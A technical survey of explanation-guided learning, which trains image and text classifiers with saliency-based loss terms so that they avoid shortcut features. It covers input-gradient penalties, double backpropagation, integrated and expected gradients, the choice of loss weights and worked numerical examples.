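# Training models to match explanation targets: saliency losses and their alternatives

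## Training a classifier on explanations as well as labels

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as photographs by the object they show or film reviews by whether the writer liked the film. Developers usually train classifiers only on labelled examples. In explanation-guided learning, an annotator also marks the part of each input that justifies its label, for example by drawing a box around the object or highlighting the relevant phrases. Training then pushes the classifier to base its output on the marked part. Researchers have applied these methods mainly to images and text. They often test them on medical images, because some public collections of chest X-rays include boxes that radiologists drew around each finding.

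### What labels leave open

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no place in the intended task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a dataset of small pictures of clothing, each with a square in the upper-left corner whose colour was linked to the type of garment. A neural network trained on these pictures can learn what a coat looks like, or it can learn that coats come with a red square. As the link was tightened, ordinary classifiers became more accurate on test pictures that kept it and less accurate on test pictures with randomly coloured squares, because they relied on the square.

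Relying on a shortcut can greatly reduce a classifier's test accuracy. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a small grey swatch to a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The swatch's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Without the swatches, it scored 98% and 96%. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) found a smaller drop on their own version of the task, from 98.8% test accuracy without swatches to 78.9% with them.

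This happens because training minimises the task loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is compared with the labels. The usual task loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Strengthening the response to the red square lowers the task loss just as well as strengthening the response to sleeves.

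Ross and colleagues also built a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in which either of two rules classifies every image correctly. In one class, the four corner pixels are the same colour and the three top-middle pixels are all different colours. Images in the other class have neither property. The network learned the corner rule every time they trained it from new random weights. More images of the same kind would not have helped, because they would all have fitted both rules.

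Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, treat this as an instance of underspecification, meaning that a training objective generally has many solutions that reach the same loss but rely on different concepts. To choose among them, a developer has to add information that the labels do not contain.

### The added term

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel or word by how much it influenced the network's output. A simple example is the input gradient, the derivative of an output score with respect to each input element. It is large where a small change to a pixel would change the output a lot. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map by combining the activations of one convolutional layer (a layer that scans an image for local patterns), weighted by gradients.

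An explanation target is the map that the developer would like to see instead, for example a mask with ones on the coat and zeros elsewhere. The explanation loss measures the mismatch between the two, and the total loss is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}, \qquad L_{\text{exp}} = D\big(A(s, x),\, M\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $s$ is the output score that the map explains, $A$ is the attribution method, $M$ is the explanation target, and $D$ is a function that grows as the map departs from the target. The weight $\lambda$ (some papers write $\alpha$) sets how much the mismatch counts. The explanation loss is a regulariser, an extra term that favours some solutions over others that fit the labels equally well. The most familiar regulariser penalises large model weights.

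In a training step on the picture of the coat, the network produces its scores, and the task loss is computed from these and the label. The attribution method works back from the score for "coat" to a map over the picture. If the map is bright on the red square while the mask covers only the coat, $D$ is large. The optimiser differentiates the total loss with respect to the weights, so the update also tends to dim the square in the map. When the map itself consists of gradients, this requires second derivatives, which add to the computation needed for training. Examples without a mask contribute only their task loss, and no masks are needed after training.

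Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. Fel and colleagues derive the same kind of sum from the problem of minimising the task loss while keeping some measured violation below a tolerance. They note that a finite $\lambda$ may not enforce this constraint exactly. Training can settle where some mismatch remains because removing it would raise the task loss by more than it would lower the weighted penalty.

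### Four choices inside the explanation loss

The formula leaves four things to decide: the attribution method, the output score, the comparison function and the target. For example, in *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained networks to detect 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays. They used Grad-CAM as the attribution method and the logit for one abnormality (the network's raw score before it becomes a probability) as the output score. The target is the union of the boxes that radiologists drew for that abnormality. To compare the map with the target, they keep the stronger part of the map and compute the share of it that falls outside the boxes, so the loss is zero when that part lies entirely inside. The loss does not require the map to fill the boxes, because a rectangle around a lesion also includes healthy tissue.

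Other researchers make different choices within the same setup. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses everyday photographs, and *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses language models that classify text.

| | Attribution method | Output score | Comparison function | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and Dubey | Grad-CAM | Logit of one abnormality | Share of strong saliency outside the mask | Radiologists' boxes |
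| Rao and colleagues | Four methods, including Grad-CAM and input times gradient | Output for one class present in the image | Four functions | Boxes around objects |
| Joshi and colleagues | Input times gradient, attention weights, or a learned extractor | Output for the correct class | Six functions | Highlighted words, or a word list for the whole task |

The output score is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Joshi and colleagues' list of four components omits it. The same network and image yield different maps depending on whether one explains the logit for "disease", the gap between the logits for "disease" and "healthy", or the corresponding probabilities. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used Grad-CAM throughout and varied only the score.

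### Two roles for binary cross-entropy

One formula turns up in two places, which makes the literature easy to misread. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) compares a yes-or-no target $t$ with a number $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{BCE}(t, q) = -\big[\,t \log q + (1 - t)\log(1 - q)\,\big]$$

When BCE is the task loss, $t$ is the label and $q$ is the predicted probability. BCE can also serve as the comparison function $D$. In that case, $t$ is the mask's value at one pixel, $q$ is the attribution map's rescaled value at the same pixel, and the loss is averaged over pixels.

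The label loss and the explanation loss can differ widely, as in a made-up picture with four cells. The first cell holds the red square, the next two hold the coat and the last is background, so the mask is 0, 1, 1, 0. If the network gives "coat" a probability of 0.9, BCE on the label is about 0.11, which is close to perfect. If its map over the cells is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, BCE between the map and the mask is about 0.90, mostly because of the red square.

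Rao and colleagues use BCE both as the classification loss and as one of their four ways to compare a map with a mask. For the comparison, they write only the part of the formula that applies inside the mask. On the four-cell picture it gives about 0.60, and the red square contributes nothing. Joshi and colleagues write it the same way. When a paper reports "BCE between map and mask", the loss may therefore not directly penalize a shortcut outside the mask, so the equation is worth checking.

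"BCE against a saliency loss" can therefore describe two experiments, and a result from one has no bearing on the other. The first compares a model trained with BCE on labels alone to one trained with BCE on labels plus an explanation loss. Faruqui and Dubey's *Explanation-Aware Learning* makes this comparison and calls the baseline "Pure BCE". In the second, both models have an explanation loss, and the researcher tests whether BCE or another function is better for comparing the map with the mask.

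### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Plausibility is how well an attribution map matches what people mark as relevant. Researchers measure it by computing the overlap between the map and a human mask. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well the map matches what the model's output depends on. Researchers measure it by altering the pixels that the map ranks highest and checking whether the output changes more than when they alter low-ranked pixels.

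The clothing pictures show how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. Suppose that a network identifies coats by the red square. A map that highlights the square is faithful, because the square drives the output, but implausible, because no annotator would mark it. Dembinsky and colleagues note that maps from their unguided models can score well on faithfulness because they highlight the shortcut. If a map for the coat network highlighted the coat instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the network was sound.

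The explanation loss depends only on the map and the target, so it directly optimises only the plausibility of one kind of map. Ross and colleagues argue that constraining a model's explanations should also bring its behaviour into line, but they explicitly make this conditional on the explanations describing that behaviour faithfully. Several experiments have found that when they don't, a model can match its targets and still use the shortcut.

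For this reason, a rise in overlap should be interpreted carefully. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, the fraction of Grad-CAM saliency inside the radiologists' boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625 for one of the four networks. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to guide training and to measure the result, and they describe the gain as better alignment with the annotations, not as direct evidence of causal faithfulness.

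### Origins before 2017

Penalties on input gradients are older than the idea of explaining a network with them. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted small changes in the input to leave the output alone, and added a term to the loss for that purpose. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes their objective as

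$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\ell$ is the task loss and $\nabla_x$ takes its gradient with respect to the input. This already has the shape of the general formula, with a target of zero everywhere. It has no human annotation in it, and it discourages sensitivity to the coat as much as sensitivity to the square.

The human side came from text classification. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, started from what they call the credit assignment problem: a long review contains many words, any of which might be responsible for its label, and a learner needs a great deal of data to work out which ones are. They asked annotators to highlight the phrases that justified each label, and called these phrases rationales. From each annotated review $x$ they made contrast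 reviews $v$ by deleting one rationale at a time. They then trained a support vector machine, here a linear classifier with one weight per word, under an additional requirement. For a positive review it reads

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

so the classifier must be less sure of its answer, by a margin $\mu$, once the evidence is gone. In a linear classifier that difference is the total contribution of the words that disappeared, so the requirement is in effect a demand on an attribution. The training objective charges for violations with a separate weight, much as $\lambda$ does. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and for most annotators marking rationales took about twice as long as giving labels alone.

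A year later, *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) replaced the deletions with a probabilistic model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight. Training maximises a product of two main factors, one for the labels given the text and one for the highlights given the text, the label and the classifier's own weights. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of a label term and a rationale term. Training can therefore select weights that fit the labels slightly worse if they account better for the highlights. The paper also suggests applying the method to images, where an annotator might circle the animals, the cages and the sign in a photograph of a zoo.

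In 2017, Ross and colleagues combined these two lines of work by penalising a network's input gradients only where an annotator had marked the input as irrelevant.

### Names for the practice

Training a classifier on explanations as well as labels has no single agreed name. Joshi and colleagues, who work on text, call it explanation regularisation, Dembinsky and colleagues call it explanation-guided learning, and Rao and colleagues call it model guidance. All three groups write the total loss as a task loss plus a weighted explanation loss.

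Explanatory interactive learning, as Friedrich and colleagues use the term, trains a model with repeated corrections from a person. The procedure selects an example, shows the person the model's prediction and explanation, obtains a correction and revises the model. The revision often adds an explanation loss, but it can also add counterexamples to the training data. On the Alignment Forum, Quintin uses the term more broadly, to include training towards generic properties of a good explanation, such as sparsity. Quintin recommends the field to alignment researchers because many of their proposals would use interpretability tools to steer training, and they can already test this approach with saliency maps, though these are imperfect tools.

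"Explanation regularisation" also has a narrower meaning, which can mislead readers. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) writes the objective with three terms: task supervision, explanation supervision and explanation regularisation. The explanation supervision term compares the map with a human target, while the explanation regularisation term has no target and only penalises maps that lack some general property. Joshi and colleagues use "explanation regularisation" to mean the survey's explanation supervision.

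## Penalising gradients on inputs marked irrelevant

The input-gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017 is still a common baseline in experiments on shortcuts, and other researchers have since used the same form of loss with other attribution maps.

### The loss term by term

For training examples $n$, inputs $d$ and classes $k$, Ross and colleagues minimise

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

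The first term is the cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The middle term is the explanation loss, and its weight $\lambda_1$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the general formula. The last term is the usual penalty on large model weights $\theta_i$.

The mask $A$ is 1 for every input that should not matter and 0 elsewhere, so its values have the opposite meaning to those of a mask drawn around the object. For the picture of the coat, $A$ would be 1 on the red square. A zero means only that no penalty applies to that pixel, so an unannotated example gets a row of zeros. If $A$ is 1 everywhere, the term discourages sensitivity to every input, much as Drucker and Le Cun's penalty does.

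Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant inputs because the gradient for a relevant input often should be small. A slight change to an example far from the decision boundary (where the model switches from one class to another) should not affect the output. They also could not know in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant one is zero.

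They also considered other uses for the same annotations. A single list of irrelevant inputs for the whole dataset would fail if a pixel showed background in one image and coat in the next. Randomly altering the marked inputs would require deciding what counts as a sensible alteration in each domain. Deleting them would treat the annotations as exact, although people mark things imprecisely. The squared penalty keeps the marked inputs but discourages the model from relying on them.

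The input gradient is also fast to compute, which matters because training needs a new map for every annotated example at every pass. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues computed the gradient for a digit image in about 0.000045 seconds. LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, took 1.54 seconds. At that rate, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take more than a day.

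The output score is the sum of the log probabilities of all classes. Ross and colleagues also tried the log probability of the predicted class alone. The two gave comparable results, but the sum was slightly more stable, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary. They did not test the probabilities of specific classes.

### A model with two inputs

A logistic model with two inputs shows what the penalty measures. Suppose that the model gives one class the probability $p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and gives the other class $1-p$. Input 2 is the shortcut, so the mask marks it. The gradient inside the penalty is

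$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-p)\,w_2 - p\,w_2 = (1-2p)\,w_2$$

With $w_2 = 3$ and $p = 0.9$, this is −2.4, and the penalty is 5.76 before multiplication by $\lambda_1$. At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is zero, however large $w_2$ is.

That zero is odd, because $p = 0.5$ is where the probability responds most to input 2. The derivative of $p$ is $p(1-p)w_2$, which is 0.75 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.27 at $p = 0.9$. In the slides for the 2017 conference talk, Ross and colleagues point out that the summed log probabilities equal, apart from the sign, $K$ times the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform guess over the $K$ classes. They call this the "distance from total uncertainty". The penalty therefore measures how quickly a marked input moves the prediction towards or away from total uncertainty. The distance is at its minimum at $p = 0.5$, so its slope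 there is zero.

This blind spot probably matters little in a model that fits its labels, because the cross-entropy pushes predictions away from 0.5. Penalising the gradient of the probability instead would create a worse blind spot. At $p = 0.99$ that gradient is only 0.03, so the loss would barely penalise a model that used the shortcut with great confidence. The gradient of the summed log probabilities has a magnitude of 2.94 at the same point. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice.

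### Shrinking every gradient

A model can lower the penalty without giving up the shortcut. Suppose the two inputs are always equal in the training data and the model starts with $w_1 = w_2 = 3$. The table tracks one training example of the first class, for which the model initially gives $p = 0.9$.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $p$ | Cross-entropy | Penalty before $\lambda_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 5.76 |
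| All weight moved to input 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Both weights halved | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The intended solution is to move all the weight to input 1, which removes the penalty and leaves the prediction unchanged. Halving both weights removes 90% of the penalty and, if $\lambda_1$ is 1, reduces the sum of the cross-entropy and the penalty from 5.87 to 0.85. But the model still relies on input 2 as much as on input 1, and its decision boundary has not moved. On test data where input 2 is misleading, it would make the same mistakes with less confidence.

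In this small model, the intended solution has the lowest total of the three, and training can reach it easily. Training a deep network does not always reach the intended solution. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, tested the penalty on a harder version of the digit task. One half of each image, chosen at random, held the digit, and the other half held a simple colour pattern that revealed the label. On test images with misleading patterns, the penalty raised average accuracy from 15.1% to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%.

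The network's gradients suggest why. Their median size was only 0.0023 on the misleading half, but this was still about a quarter of their size on the half with the digit, so the penalty had weakened the response to both halves. For comparison, Heo and colleagues trained a network to classify images correctly whatever values the marked pixels took. Its gradients on the misleading half were far larger, at 6.7, but only a twentieth of those on the half with the digit. Heo and colleagues blame the penalised network's weak response to the digit on over-smoothing, which means that the output changes too little with any input.

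*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports a similar effect on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign cases have a coloured patch beside them. The penalised network became insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. Accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 51.7% to 63.0%, but average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%.

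The penalty also constrains the model only at the training examples. Heo and colleagues fitted a small network to points in a plane, where the vertical position was the input to ignore. The decision boundary ran almost straight up beside each training point, as the penalty requires, but curved between points, so a larger vertical move could still change the predicted class. The boundary became straight only when they added a strong penalty on the model's weights, which smooths its response to every input. Ghitu and colleagues propose a variant that penalises the largest gradient on the marked inputs within a region around each example.

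### Experiments with known shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on datasets where they knew which rules a classifier could learn. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units and set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 in most experiments.

On Toy Color, a dataset of five-by-five-pixel images, ordinary training always produced the corner rule. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the top-middle rule instead. To follow the change, they varied $\lambda_1$ and the number of annotated examples, and recorded where the largest gradients fell on 1,000 test images. The network switched gradually, using a mixture of both rules over a wide range of settings.

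A complete switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. It took only 50, or 0.2%, when every minibatch (the small group of examples, here 256, used to compute each training update) contained annotated examples. The frequency of annotated examples during training can therefore matter more than their total number. If 50 are scattered at random among roughly 20,000 examples, about half of the minibatches contain none, and those updates depend only on the labels.

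Annotations also changed how many labels the network needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, it reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without annotations. Marking only the corners as irrelevant reduced accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-middle rule is harder to learn from data, because three pixels can take different colours in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

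Each of the 100 examples in the Iris-Cancer dataset combines 30 measurements from a breast tumour with four from an iris flower in an unrelated dataset, and the species of iris always matches the tumour's class. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits into training and test data was 92%. It fell to 81% when the iris measurements were removed from the test set, so the network had been relying on them. Marking those four inputs as irrelevant during training made accuracy almost the same with and without them.

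Decoy MNIST adds a grey four-by-four-pixel swatch to a randomly chosen corner of each digit image. In the training images, the swatch for digit $y$ has shade $255 - 25y$, where 0 is black and 255 is white. Marking the swatches as irrelevant raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, which the same network also reached on ordinary MNIST.

Ghitu and colleagues repeated the test with a different small network and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The penalty raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2% and accuracy on the worst group of test images from 22.4% to 85.4%.

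These results show that the penalty can change which rule a network learns, since the shortcuts in Iris-Cancer and Decoy MNIST did not work on the test data. However, the conditions were favourable because Ross and colleagues had planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew exactly which inputs to mark.

### Choosing λ

Developers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by training several models and keeping the one that scores best on a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training. This fails if the validation set contains the same shortcut as the training data. In Decoy MNIST, if the swatches were also informative in the held-back images, a network that used them would score higher, and $\lambda_1 = 0$ would probably score best.

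Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the weighted explanation term are roughly equal, a rule that does not depend on validation accuracy. When they plotted test accuracy against $\lambda_1$, it was highest where the two terms had similar sizes at the start of training. Setting $\lambda_1$ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. With much larger values, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than random guessing.

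The rule concerns the sizes of the terms because the raw value of $\lambda_1$ means little outside a particular set-up. The explanation term is a sum over marked inputs, so it grows with the area of the mask. It also depends on the units of the inputs. If a developer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the same network has gradients 255 times smaller, and the penalty, which squares the gradients, shrinks by a factor of about 65,000.

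Balancing the loss terms does not guarantee that a model has stopped using the shortcut. Ross and colleagues could check their rule because they had test data without the shortcut. In their digit task, Heo and colleagues gave each validation image the colour pattern of a randomly chosen wrong label, then used these images to pick the best of four values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000. A poor choice of $\lambda$ therefore probably does not explain the penalty's weak result there. But a developer can build this kind of validation set only after identifying the shortcut and finding a way to alter it.

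### Finding other rules without annotations

When nobody knows what the shortcut is, there is nothing to mark. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation, which uses one model's gradients as the mask for the next:

1. Train a model with no mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the whole training set. In each example, mark the inputs whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one.
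3. Train a new model with the penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add the inputs on which the new model relies to the mask, and repeat.

They often set $c$ to 0.67, which marked 2–5% of the inputs in each round. The procedure ends when accuracy drops or the gradients stop moving to new places. An expert then examines the models and chooses the one whose explanations make the most sense. The expert can also concentrate on examples where the models disagree, since that is where the choice of rule changes the prediction.

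On Toy Color, the first model used the corner rule and the second used the top-middle rule. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected with only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, the first model relied on the swatches. The second matched the accuracy of a network trained on clean digits, even though no one had marked the swatches as irrelevant. Later models relied partly on the swatches again. On Iris-Cancer, the later models relied less on the iris measurements, and their test accuracy rose while their training accuracy fell.

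The results were less clear when the network had to sort online posts into atheist and Christian discussion groups. The influential words changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible, but test accuracy was unstable. No planted shortcut distinguished a right model from a wrong one, so the expert would have had to choose by judgement alone.

The procedure can fail at the first step if the initial model uses all the inputs. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives an example with two inputs that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either input is enough to classify every example, but an ordinary network learns a diagonal boundary that depends on both. The mask then covers both inputs, so the penalty on every later model is uniform and doesn't favour one input over the other.

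Ross's solution is to train the models at the same time and penalise similarity between their gradients. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, develop this into the loss

$$\sum_{a} L_{\text{task}}(\theta_a) + \lambda \sum_{a<b}\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_a(x),\, \nabla_x f_b(x)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ index the models and $f_a$ is the output of model $a$. The squared cosine is 1 when two gradients point along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. It depends only on direction, so shrinking every gradient does not lower it. They again choose $\lambda$ so that the two terms start at a comparable size.

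The method was tested on data with eight inputs, where any one of four rules, each using its own pair of inputs, gave the correct label. Ordinary neural networks, logistic regression and decision trees all learned blends of the rules. Four networks trained together each learned something close to a different rule. The developer has to choose how many models to train, but too high a number tended to show up as low training accuracy.

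On raw images, two networks can have input gradients at right angles without using different evidence. They can have very large gradients on pixels that never vary in the data, which doesn't reduce accuracy, or they can use different pixels from the same object. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez therefore suggest first compressing each image into a few learned features and comparing the gradients with respect to those.

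## The attribution method inside the loss

An explanation loss can use attribution methods other than the input gradient. These alternatives correct some of the input gradient's faults but have drawbacks of their own. Most of these methods date from 2020 or earlier and remain in use. For example, Faruqui and Dubey trained with Grad-CAM in 2026, and the variant that Ghitu and colleagues proposed in 2025 still penalises input gradients.

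An attribution method used in training must be fast, and its map must be differentiable with respect to the network's weights. The need for speed rules out LIME and similar methods. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found that two newer methods for text, ALTI and DecompX, gave more faithful maps than the methods used in training. But on long texts both ran out of memory or took far too long, even when processing only two texts at a time, so the researchers used them only to inspect trained models.

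### Differentiating a gradient

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss by working backwards through the layers. An input gradient also comes from a backward pass. When the loss contains one, the optimiser has to differentiate through that pass too, which is double backpropagation. Etmann sets out the steps for a network of $L$ layers, where layer $j$ computes $z_j = W_j x_{j-1} + b_j$ and then applies an activation function, $x_j = g(z_j)$:

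1. **Forward pass.** Compute every $z_j$ and $x_j$, ending with the output score.
2. **Backward pass.** Start from $\xi_L$, the derivative of the score with respect to the last layer's output. For each layer from the top down, compute $\zeta_j = g'(z_j)\odot\xi_j$ and $\xi_{j-1} = W_j^\top\zeta_j$, where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The last result, $\xi_0$, is the input gradient, and the explanation loss follows from it.
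3. **Back through the backward pass.** Start from $q_0$, the derivative of the explanation loss with respect to the map. Step 2 ran from output to input, so this pass runs from input to output: $q_j = g'(z_j)\odot W_j q_{j-1}$.
4. **Back through the forward pass.** The slopes $g'(z_j)$ in step 2 depend on the activations, which depend on the weights below them. A last pass from the top down computes $\eta_j$, the derivative of the explanation loss with respect to $z_j$.

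The derivative with respect to a layer's weights is then

$$\nabla_{W_j} L_{\text{exp}} = \zeta_j\, q_{j-1}^\top + \eta_j\, x_{j-1}^\top$$

The first term comes from the weights' direct role in computing the map, and the second from their effect on the activations.

Etmann counts the linear operations that these passes need. For a network with $L$ layers, an ordinary training step takes $2L-1$. Adding a penalty on the gradient of the task loss raises this to $4L-1$, and a penalty on the gradient of another score generally raises it to $5L-2$, because fewer results can be reused. For 16 layers, the counts are 31, 63 and 78.

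Penalising a separate map for every class takes far more computation. With ten classes and 16 layers, the penalty alone takes 486 operations, or 351 with a shortcut that Etmann derives for ReLU networks. Rao and colleagues avoid this extra computation by penalising only one map per image, for a class picked at random from those present in the image.

Memory use also rises, because the computer must store the results of the backward pass as well as the activations. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, estimate that even the simplest gradient-based methods more than double the memory needed for a batch. When they applied Ross and colleagues' penalty to VGG16, a large image network, they had to limit batches to 16 images.

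### Zero second derivatives in ReLU networks

ReLU, a common activation function, outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 or 0, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $z = 0$, where it does not exist. A gradient penalty can still train a ReLU network because the input gradient is a product of weights.

A network with one hidden unit computes $s = v\,\text{ReLU}(wx + b)$, with $w = 2$, $v = 3$, $b = 1$ and $x = 1$. The unit is on, so the input gradient is $vw = 6$ and the squared penalty is 36. The penalty's derivative is 36 with respect to $w$ and 24 with respect to $v$, so training shrinks both weights. Its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so the penalty does not change $b$, even though lowering $b$ past −2 would switch the unit off and cut the penalty to zero.

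Etmann shows that this holds generally. When the loss penalises the gradient of a logit in a ReLU network, the penalty never changes the biases directly. Step 4 is then unnecessary, which reduces the count to $4L-1$.

The sudden drops make the loss surface discontinuous, which could destabilise training. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch eases this problem because the average has more but smaller jumps, and demonstrates this on a small network fitted to a sine curve.

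Another remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, which has a similar shape but no kink. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) shows that softplus's slope is the logistic function $\sigma(z)$ and its second derivative is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is positive everywhere and at most 1/4. In the one-unit example, the penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ becomes about 3.1, so training can also lower the bias.

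Training can also become unstable simply because the explanation loss is much larger than the task loss. Friedrich and colleagues found that this made gradients explode, so they capped the explanation loss.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

An input gradient describes only the effect of small changes. The function $s(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although the output would fall to 0 if $x$ fell to 0. If $x$ were a shortcut, a gradient penalty would miss it, a problem known as saturation.

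Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the input's value, $A_i = x_i\,\partial s/\partial x_i$, which adds almost no computation. It fails under saturation in the same way as the plain gradient. The attribution is also zero for any input whose value is zero, so if black pixels have the value zero, the loss cannot penalise the model for relying on a black shortcut.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input:

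$$\text{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

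Integrated gradients needs about 20 to 300 gradient computations to approximate the integral for each map, and training has to differentiate through all of them. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work on text in which this made training up to 30 times slower, even with backpropagation through only part of the network. The choice of baseline also affects the map, since black pixels always receive zero attribution when the baseline is black.

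### Expected gradients as a training prior

Erion and colleagues' answer is expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data $D$. They write the double average as one expectation:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

A training step can estimate this from one random training example $x'$ and one random position $\alpha$, which takes one extra gradient computation. Other examples in the batch can serve as the baselines, so the step doesn't need to load more data. Over many steps, the estimates cover the whole training set.

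With a baseline of 0, a single estimate in the saturation example is 2 half of the time and 0 the other half, which averages to the correct attribution of 1. The average of the squared estimates, however, is 2, while the square of the true attribution is 1. A squared penalty on a single sample is therefore noisier and stricter, but it does detect the saturated shortcut.

Erion and colleagues use the term attribution prior for any penalty on a model's attributions, including penalties that have no human target. In three experiments they applied such penalties to expected gradients and compared them with penalties on plain gradients:

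- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the penalty encouraged neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions. With expected gradients, the network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on very noisy images, which the gradient version did not achieve. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. When they chose $\lambda$ to keep accuracy within one percentage point of the baseline, both versions gave only modest robustness.
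- For predicting how leukaemia samples respond to drugs, the penalty encouraged related genes to have similar attributions. It improved predictions with expected gradients, but not significantly with plain gradients.
- For predicting ten-year survival from the records of only 100 patients, a penalty that concentrated attribution on a few features gave better predictions and sparser models with expected gradients than the gradient penalties did.

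The first two comparisons hold the penalty fixed and change the attribution method, so they are good evidence that the method matters. However, they concern general properties such as smoothness rather than agreement with a human mask.

It is also unclear how many baselines training needs. Erion and colleagues say one is enough, but they base this on the image experiments. For baselines, they used ten examples with the gene data and all 100 training examples with the patient data.

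### Networks without bias terms

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, make integrated gradients cheap by changing the network. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, then multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every layer's output by $\alpha$ too, so $s(\alpha x) = \alpha s(x)$. The gradient is then the same all along the line from zero to $x$, and the integral becomes

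$$\text{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

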